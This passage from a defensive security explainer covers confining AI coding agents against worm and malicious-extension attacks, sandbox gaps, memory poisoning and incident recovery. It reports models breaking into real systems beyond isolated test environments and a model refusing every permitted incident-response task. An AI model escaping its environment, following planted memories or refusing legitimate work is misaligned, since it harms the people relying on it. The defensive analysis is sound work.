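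| Setup | What the attacker could read | Where persistence would sit | What would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's account, editor started with administrator rights | Almost everything on the computer (I) | SSH key and startup entry; on Windows, a task running as SYSTEM (R) | All of these, with a working login on a Mac (I) |
| Same account without administrator rights | The user's files, source code and developer tools (R) | SSH key and startup entry in the user's account (R) | Both, though logins fail on most computers (R) |
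| Separate account | That account's files, plus any that other accounts leave readable (I) | The separate account (I) | Both, but the startup entry runs only when that account signs in (I) |
| Disposable VM | Files in the VM and in shared folders (I) | The VM (I) | Neither (I) |
| Separate machine with its own credentials | Files on that machine (I) | That machine (I) | Both, until someone cleans or rebuilds the machine (I) |

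Administrator rights mattered less than the first row suggests. Cursor expected the SSH step to fail except in "highly unusual circumstances" where someone had started the editor with those rights. Even on an administrator's account, Windows and macOS start most programs without the extra rights until the user confirms. The code contained no exploit for gaining administrator rights. According to Hall, its request for them could succeed only if the computer was set to grant them without a password or the user had recently entered one.

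A VM would have contained the backdoor, but the way developers set up VMs might also have let it work. They often give the user account in a Linux VM passwordless administrator rights, and many run the SSH service to connect to it. The extension's Linux code tried to start that service. Cursor found no tampered Linux build, but a similar attack could give someone a working login to the VM and access to any credentials and shared folders inside. Limiting outgoing connections would have stopped the extension from opening its tunnel.

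**Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 versions**

| Setup | What the attacker could read | Where persistence would sit | What would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's account with administrator rights in use | The user's credentials (R) and some protected system secrets (I) | Background services, and hooks in projects on the computer and on GitHub (R) | All of these (R) |
| Same account without administrator rights | The user's credentials (R) | The same places (R) | All of these (R) |
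| Separate account | Credentials in that account, plus readable files elsewhere (I) | That account, and any project it can change (I) | Services in that account, and hooks that the developer may later run (I) |
| Disposable VM with the developer's GitHub login | Credentials in the VM and in shared folders (I) | The VM, shared projects and the developer's repositories on GitHub (I) | Hooks in shared projects and on GitHub (I) |
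| Separate machine with its own credentials | The agent's credentials (I) | That machine, and repositories the agent's account can change (I) | Services until someone cleans the machine, and hooks in those repositories (I) |

The worm searched more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations, by Carlsen-Phelan's count. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) lists the worm's targets, including cloud keys, SSH keys, command histories, VPN settings, cryptocurrency wallets, Slack login cookies and Claude settings. Nearly all of these files belong to the user. Administrator rights would have added only a few secrets, such as the computer's own SSH keys and its Docker container settings.

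The worm's background services didn't need those rights either. One checked with GitHub every 60 seconds that a stolen token still worked, and was written to delete the user's home folder if the token's owner had revoked it. In a separate account or a VM, that should delete only the home folder there, including anything writable the user has shared into that folder.

A separate machine in the cloud has a further weakness. Cloud providers let a machine request temporary credentials from an internal address, so that nobody has to store a key on its disk. The worm contacted those addresses too. If a company gives the agent's machine broad rights to its cloud systems, the worm could obtain those rights without a stored key.

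### How the boundary fails

#### A shared kernel

The agent normally shares the laptop's kernel unless it runs in a VM or on a separate machine. NVIDIA considers this a risk because coding agents run arbitrary code by design, so an attacker can have them run code that directly targets a kernel flaw.

This is a strong reason to use a VM when the code comes from strangers. But neither the extension nor the worm needed a kernel flaw, because the user's account already gave the attackers what they wanted. Attackers would have more reason to look for such flaws if most developers confined their agents.

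#### Shared folders

DTEX's *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* describes how someone can give NanoClaw, an agent that runs in a container, access to a folder of personal files that it normally couldn't read. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats, treats this as possible preparation for data theft. An honest employee might do the same to get help with documents.

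DTEX's monitoring software can't record activity inside the container, which seems to be a disadvantage of separation. However, the programs that start and manage the container run on the laptop, where the software can record them. In DTEX's tests, these records sometimes showed activity more clearly than when OpenClaw ran directly on the laptop, because there it could run as a single long-lived process that seldom opened a shell.

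Sharing a folder is riskier when both sides can change it. Suppose an agent in a VM installs a package containing the worm, and the worm adds its hook to a project folder shared with the laptop. When the developer opens that project on the laptop, the hook runs there with the developer's permissions, so the attacker reaches the laptop without breaking out of the VM.

Storage that outlasts a VM creates a similar problem. Moltworker can save conversation history and paired devices so that they survive a restart, and an attacker's instruction in that history might survive too. VentureBeat suggests doing without this storage for a simple security test. Even without it, a VM that runs for months accumulates old code and credentials, and NVIDIA warns that an attacker could reuse them.

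#### Hooks outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover hooks, so when a developer opened an infected project, the worm's hook could run outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. A sandbox around the whole agent program would limit the hook but not the VS Code task, because the editor starts that task. To contain both, the sandbox has to enclose the whole editor.

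#### Open network access

Limits on outgoing connections make it harder for an attacker to send out stolen data, but a coding agent usually needs access to some sites. The worm first tried to send the data to a web address that resembled TanStack's. According to Semgrep, if its main and backup channels both failed, it created a public repository under the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the encrypted data there. A company that blocked the attacker's server could still let the data out through GitHub, one of the sites coding agents most commonly need.

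Closing this route requires limiting both which sites the agent can contact and what it can do on GitHub. For example, a token that can change only one existing repository shouldn't let the worm create a new public one. The worm could still try to write the data to the existing repository.

VentureBeat reported that in early 2026, OpenClaw by default accepted connections through every network the computer was on and trusted connections from the same computer without asking for credentials. Running OpenClaw in its own account doesn't change this, because all accounts on a computer share its internal network. A program in another account could give the agent orders, and a hijacked agent could try to contact services that the developer runs for testing. A firewall rule or a separate machine can block these connections, but a separate machine on an open office network may still reach other computers.

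### Can another account on a Mac read the owner's files?

McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* reports that a separate account didn't keep an agent away from its owner's files. The author, who works in business operations, not security, put OpenClaw on a dedicated Mac mini in an account without administrator rights. From that account, the author could see into their own home folder and reported read access to documents, downloads and OneDrive files. The author wasn't sure why the account had this access.

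Apple's *Mac User Guide* supports part of this. It states that everyone with an account on a Mac can read files in another user's Public folder and in the computer's Shared folder, though only the owner can edit or delete them. These permissions don't explain access to documents or downloads.

On macOS 26, all users can by default enter the top level of each other's home folders but not Apple's standard folders inside, according to a US military security requirement reproduced in STIG-A-View's *The macOS system must secure users' home folders*. Tenable's *5.1.1 Ensure Home Folders Are Secure* adds that other users can see into each new folder the owner creates, because of its default permissions.

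A OneDrive folder at the top of the home folder could fall into that gap, which may explain what the author found. macOS should have blocked access to Documents and Downloads. Perhaps the author had changed the permissions on those folders, or saw their names and assumed their contents were readable too. The claim that an agent can read every file is therefore too strong for macOS, but the warning about a separate account is sound.

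macOS also lets users decide which apps can open their Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, as Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains. This control applies to apps and doesn't replace the permissions between accounts. It gives little protection against an agent in the owner's own account if the owner has already given the terminal app access, because commands started there generally have the same access.

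The remedy is to make the home folder private to its owner before installing the agent. The military requirement also accepts a weaker setting, which lets other users pass through the home folder but not list what is in it. With that setting, a program can still open a readable folder, such as "OneDrive", by guessing its name.

These gaps let the agent read files, but it usually can't change them. Like Codex's accounts on Windows, the separate account therefore protects the owner better against persistence than against the theft of secrets.

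### A separate machine with the same logins

The Mac mini test used a separate computer, bought to keep personal files away from the agent, but another account on that computer held OneDrive files. Signing the agent in to the owner's accounts would reduce the separation further.

Suppose a developer buys a Mac mini for an agent and signs it in to their usual email and GitHub accounts. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't read files that exist only on the developer's laptop. But they can search the email for confidential documents, and may be able to reset passwords for services that send reset links by email. They can also copy the developer's private repositories and change any that the login allows.

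The attacker may then reach the laptop as well, even if the two computers have no direct connection. Any hook that the worm adds to a project on GitHub reaches the laptop when the developer next updates the copy of the project there.

A stolen credential can also lead to others. Microsoft analysed a later variant of the worm that spread through more than 400 npm packages. The malware used the credentials it found to sign in to npm, GitHub, Amazon's cloud and two systems where companies keep secrets, then retrieved any other secrets they gave access to. The damage depended on what each credential could access, so a separate machine holding the same credentials would have given the attacker the same access.

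At the software company Grafana Labs, a single stolen credential gave an attacker access to the company's code. The company says in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that a worm first ran on 11 May on machines that automatically build and test its software, rather than on a developer's laptop. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken but missed one, which belonged to an automated GitHub account. About two and a half days later, an attacker began using it to change code, and later that day started copying the company's repositories.

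The attacker took Grafana Labs' entire collection of code repositories, including private ones, and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. Grafana Labs found no unauthorised access to its customers' production systems, and the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the code that users receive. Running the worm on a separate machine did not protect the private repositories, because that machine held a credential that gave access to them.

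The VS Code editor lets extensions share the user's GitHub login. Isaschar's *Revoking Your Token Won't Save You* describes malicious extensions that abuse this and can keep access after the developer uninstalls them and cancels the token. Isaschar works for Knostic, which sells security for coding agents and benefits from alarm about such attacks. But shared access to the login would be just as useful to a malicious extension inside a VM.

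Changes on GitHub also remain after the machine that made them is deleted. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that a related worm's start-up hooks were in 123 repositories across dozens of accounts. In one case, the worm changed five repositories in 49 seconds. An analyst would have had almost no chance to isolate the machine before the changes were made.

#### Giving the agent its own accounts

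The separate machine does better than the VM in the worm's table mainly because it has its own credentials. If the VM used those credentials instead of the developer's, the two would protect the developer's repositories about equally well. The separate machine is still safer if an attacker can break out of a VM, but a VM is easier to delete.

A developer could give the agent a GitHub account that can change only its own copy of a project. The agent would propose changes, and a person would decide whether to add them to the official version. The reviewer should read new hooks and editor settings on GitHub's website before opening the project in an editor, because opening it could run them. Grafana Labs has since introduced a service that issues short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and has begun to divide its repositories among separate GitHub organisations.

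VentureBeat recommends giving assistants such as OpenClaw throwaway accounts for the first 30 days. The agent gets a new email address with no contacts or forwarding rules, and a calendar of invented events. The owner can then watch how it handles hostile messages without risking anything important.

This works well for a trial, but an assistant can't arrange real meetings from an invented calendar. An assistant that answers the owner's email needs access to at least some of it, and anyone who hijacks the assistant gets the same access. The owner can forward only certain messages to the assistant's own address, or accept the risk to the mailbox. Either way, a separate machine protects the files on the laptop.

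### Testing the boundary

Many of these failures come from how people set up the barrier, so its owner has to test it. OpenClaw's built-in security audit found only one problem on the Mac mini, a firewall that was switched off. It checks OpenClaw's own settings, not the permissions on other people's files. The readable folders were found by switching to the agent's account and trying to open them.

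A setup mistake can defeat even an environment built for dangerous tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that a configuration error had connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet, and that its models had broken into real systems outside them.

VentureBeat advises people to try to reach resources outside the sandbox, confirm that stopping the sandbox ends every connection, and check what the saved storage still contains. The owner should separately list every repository, mailbox and cloud system that the agent's logins can open. The owner should repeat all these checks after sharing another folder, approving another site or signing the agent in to another account.

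## Does rebuilding the machine remove the attacker?

Rebuilding a computer or VM means wiping it and recreating it from a known clean state, so nobody has to find every change the attacker made. After the worm wave of August 2026, Yassin and Rapoport advised companies to rebuild both developers' computers and build machines from trusted images instead of just deleting the malicious files. Microsoft advises owners to treat machines that run OpenClaw as disposable.

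Critics object that an attacker may hold access that was never on the machine. In the Cursor intrusion, for example, the attacker got in with credentials left in stored recordings of agent sessions. Wiping the computers that ran those sessions would not have cancelled the credentials.

Few advocates of rebuilding deny this. Microsoft also tells companies to replace credentials, as do Yassin and Rapoport. The practical disagreement is about how much work remains after a rebuild.

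### What a rebuild clears and what it leaves

| What the attacker left or took | After a rebuild | What else the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Startup entries and scheduled tasks | Gone | Nothing |
| Replaced programs and altered shell settings | Gone | Avoid restoring the old settings files |
| Hooks that exist only on that computer | Gone | Avoid restoring them from a backup |
| Stolen tokens, cloud keys and private SSH keys | Still work | Revoke them at each service |
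| Account consents | Still active | Withdraw them in the online service |
| Hooks in a repository on GitHub | Return with the next download | Remove them from every branch |
| Synced editor or agent settings | Return when the user signs in | Clean the synced copy |
| False memories in an agent's backup | Return with the backup | Read the memories before restoring them |

The first three rows apply when the rebuild starts from something clean. A dev container's configuration is part of the project, so an attacker who can edit the project could add a command that runs whenever someone creates the container. Deleting and recreating the container would then run the attacker's code again.

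Replacing a stolen credential doesn't always cancel the old one. SANS, a security training organisation, tells victims of the August worm to revoke credentials, "not merely rotate" them. One GitHub app authorisation can cover several tokens, issued to different computers or at different sign-ins. Cancelling one token leaves the others working until the user revokes the whole authorisation.

Attackers can plant automated jobs in repositories as well as hooks. If the August worm stole a GitHub token with the right permission, it added a job called "Run Copilot" that packaged the repository's secrets for the attacker to collect. Such jobs usually run on GitHub's own machines, so rebuilding the developer's laptop doesn't stop them. Microsoft also tells investigators to check any software produced by affected build machines, which customers may already have installed.

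Matsuoka warns that infected machines can reinfect rebuilt ones. This could happen if two developers share a project and only one of them rebuilds.

### Can investigators find everything without a rebuild?

If investigators could reliably find every change an attacker made, cleaning a computer would work as well as rebuilding it. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well AI agents investigate compromised computers. Each agent receives a copy of a compromised server's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It must report what happened and write a plan to fix the server.

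The researchers built ten servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows, and chose the mix of attacks after analysing 372 real compromised cloud hosts. They attacked each server over a network through a real flaw or a weak setting, then saved its disk. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts. On one server, the two alerts covered a reverse shell and its outgoing connection, but not the attacker's SSH key, cron entry, login hook or boot script.

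#### How the scoring works

Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, each covering one thing an investigator should find or fix. An agent can earn three points for detection, by finding the problem, giving enough evidence and tracing it to the right cause. It can earn two for planning, by proposing a correct fix and a complete one. If $s_c$ is the agent's score on checkpoint $c$, $M$ the maximum and $N$ the number of checkpoints in a category, the category score is

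$$S=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\frac{s_c}{M}$$

An agent that finds a malicious cron entry and proves it, but blames the wrong cause, scores two out of three, or 67%. So a detection score of 60% doesn't mean the agent found 60% of the problems.

Three AI models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every report, and the researchers averaged their scores. A human expert independently scored a sample covering 60 checkpoints and was within one point of the models' scores on 98% of them.

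#### The results

The researchers tested 23 models in the same agent program, OpenCode. The table gives the models' average scores and those of a conventional scanner that inspects a disk without running anything on the computer.

| Category | Agents, detection | Disk scanner, detection | Agents, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files, processes and addresses | 75.4% | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Weak settings | 69.1% | 20.7% | 55.3% |
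| Software vulnerabilities | 63.3% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Quality of the investigation and response | 59.9% | Not scored | 31.8% |
| Persistence | 58.8% | 2.1% | 36.7% |

Persistence had the lowest detection score because agents tended to follow the alerts. A running malicious program often triggers an alert that leads the agent to the program's file. A startup entry may do nothing until the next restart, so finding it requires a systematic search of the whole disk. Qwen3.7 Max had the highest score for detecting persistence, at 79.0%.

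Agents planned poorly partly because they couldn't plan to remove something they hadn't found. They also often stopped after the obvious first fix, for example ending a malicious process without replacing the leaked credentials or checking that the fix had worked. No model earned even half the planning points for persistence, and none completely detected and fixed the problems on any server.

The scanner did far worse on persistence because it compares files with known malware, software versions with lists of known flaws, and settings with fixed rules. A cron entry that starts an unfamiliar program may match none of these. An agent can read the entry, inspect the program and connect both to a login an hour earlier. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they had the alerts as well as the disk. It is also weak evidence about EDR, which records changes as they happen.

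Wang and colleagues then gave some agents a general investigation routine, which was based on how human experts work and contained no answers. On persistence, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score rose from 68% to 88% and its planning score from 49% to 75%. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from poor search methods, which a company can correct with better instructions. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had finished the routine.

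One server had a worm that spread through npm packages, much like Mini Shai-Hulud, and only two alerts pointed to it. The best planning score on this task was 65.5%, and Opus 4.7 refused every attempt on safety grounds. A company that plans to use an AI agent in an emergency should test beforehand whether the agent will do the work. Newer models may well score higher than the 23 tested.

These results favour rebuilding, because a rebuild also removes the startup entries that an investigator missed. But the company still needs a good investigation to find the tokens, consents and repositories that a rebuild doesn't affect.

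### Routine rebuilds and contaminated backups

Microsoft advises owners of OpenClaw machines to reinstall regularly, and to rebuild immediately if the agent behaves oddly. Its reason is that an attacker may persist by subtly changing a setting, which leaves no obvious malware to find. Regular rebuilds limit how long such a change can last, even if nobody notices it. If the owner rebuilds every seven days and an attack is equally likely at any time, a backdoor lasts three and a half days on average and never more than seven. An attacker can still do a lot in that time, and the limit no longer holds if the rebuild restores the backdoor.

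Microsoft says that a backup of the whole OpenClaw folder may be inappropriate if an attacker might have the credentials in it. A backup of only the workspace folder leaves out the credentials but includes the agent's instructions and memories, where an attacker may have added a rule about whom to email or which website to trust. If the owner restores that rule, the agent will still follow it, even though the new machine has a fresh operating system.

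A snapshot, which is a saved copy of a whole VM, has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a company takes one every night and keeps each for 14 days. An attacker plants a false memory on 1 March, and the company discovers it on 20 March. Every remaining snapshot contains the memory, because the last clean one expired in mid-March. A clean copy survives only if the company keeps backups for longer than the attack goes unnoticed. Planted instructions can wait for weeks, so two weeks of backups may not be enough.

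A better arrangement is to keep a reviewed copy from the agent's first setup and add later memories and settings only after someone has read them. Matsuoka recommends keeping backup credentials separate from the agent and storing backup versions that nobody can alter, since an agent with access to its own backups could damage them. Matsuoka also warns against resetting only one kind of state. An owner who clears the agent's memory but restores its old skills may also restore the attacker's instructions.

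### Recovering one laptop

Suppose EDR software reports that a script started by a coding agent has added a LaunchAgent to a developer's Mac. The developer uses the Mac to change company code on GitHub and publish npm packages, and keeps a cloud key on its disk. Nobody knows yet whether a worm added the LaunchAgent.

The company should first isolate the Mac but leave it running, because shutting it down would erase the evidence in its memory. It has to do this before revoking any tokens, because Mini Shai-Hulud's token checker may delete the user's home folder once a stolen token stops working. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how this trap changed one company's response, and VentureBeat reports the same danger, citing an analysis by the security company Wiz. Isolation should prevent the checker from detecting the revocation because it can't reach GitHub, although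 an attacker could write a checker that also deletes files when it loses its connection.

Staff should next preserve evidence by copying the disk, the computer's memory if they have the tools, and the agent's logs, settings and saved memories. SANS warns that the August worm's token checker deletes itself after about 24 hours. One of the checker's files records when it started, which helps staff work out how long the credentials were exposed. Staff should read the copied files as text and not open the project in an editor, because the editor could run the project's hooks.

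Staff can then revoke credentials from a clean device. SANS advises removing the token checker before revoking anything. That is essential if the Mac will go back online with its old disk. If the Mac is securely isolated and staff have copied the disk and plan to wipe it, they can probably revoke the credentials straight away. SANS would start with the npm token, so that the worm can't publish more infected packages, then move on to GitHub, the cloud and any other credentials that were in files on the Mac. This is also the time to end signed-in sessions and withdraw any account consents that nobody recognises.

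Staff should check the repositories next, because otherwise the developer may download the attacker's hook onto the new system. They should use GitHub's website to search every branch for unexpected hooks, editor tasks, instruction files and automated jobs. They should also look for npm releases that nobody intended, new public repositories under the developer's name and unusual activity in the cloud logs. The copied agent configuration may contain a malicious skill or tool server that colleagues have also installed. Anyone who opened an infected project needs the same checks on their computer.

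Erasing the Mac and reinstalling macOS from a trusted source is worth doing only after that. The developer can restore documents and download the reviewed code, but should leave out the old startup entries, shell settings, editor extensions and agent folder. Recreating those by hand, or reading them and then copying them a line at a time, is safer. Settings sync should stay off until someone has checked the online copy. The new credentials should go only on the rebuilt Mac, with narrower permissions if the work allows.

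The company then has to watch for the attacker's return. A failed attempt to use a revoked token confirms that the attacker took it. A hook that reappears in a repository suggests that another computer is still infected or that staff missed a credential. A first day without attacker activity is weak evidence that the cleanup worked. About two and a half days after the worm ran at Grafana Labs, the attacker began using the one credential the company had missed. Cursor blocked the last attempt it saw from its attacker on 1 November, three days after it removed the malicious extension.

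### Why Cursor's order was different

Cursor published five steps for customers who had installed the October 2026 extension. Credentials come last in that list but third in the recovery of the Mac.

| Step | The Mac in the example | Cursor's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolate | Check for the attacker's SSH key |
| 2 | Preserve evidence | Search the company's security records |
| 3 | Revoke credentials from a clean device | Isolate affected computers |
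| 4 | Inspect repositories and agent configuration | Remove the backdoor and consider a rebuild |
| 5 | Rebuild | Replace credentials and sessions from a trusted system |
| 6 | Restore selectively | |
| 7 | Watch for the attacker's return | |

Cursor began with checks because up to 5,000 people needed to find out whether they were affected, whereas the Mac's owner already had an alert. Cursor's quick check looks for the label on the attacker's key, and a machine without that label counts as unaffected. An attacker who had logged in could have changed the label, so the wider search in the second step is important.

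Cursor doesn't explain why credentials come last, but its order suits this attack. The extension sent no passwords and the remote login usually failed, so the attacker probably had few credentials to use before they were replaced. Removing the backdoor first also protects the new credentials if the developer keeps using the same computer. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that Sophos advised the same order. Mini Shai-Hulud stole credentials as soon as it ran, so its victims have much more reason to revoke them early.

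Cursor also left the decision about rebuilding to its customers. It supplied scripts that remove the extension, startup entries, tunnel processes and SSH key, and report an error if any of them remain. Running the scripts is a reasonable alternative to rebuilding if the attacker could not have logged in, because researchers know what the extension changed. A rebuild is safer on a Mac that already had Remote Login on, because the attacker could have logged in and made changes the scripts don't look for.

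Cursor did more internally than it asked its customers to do. It replaced every exposed credential it found, starting with the riskiest, and then replaced all the others in use across its internal systems. It redeployed its production systems, although it had found no intrusion there. Where its suppliers allowed, it also restricted its credentials to certain networks, so that an attacker who steals one can't use it from elsewhere.
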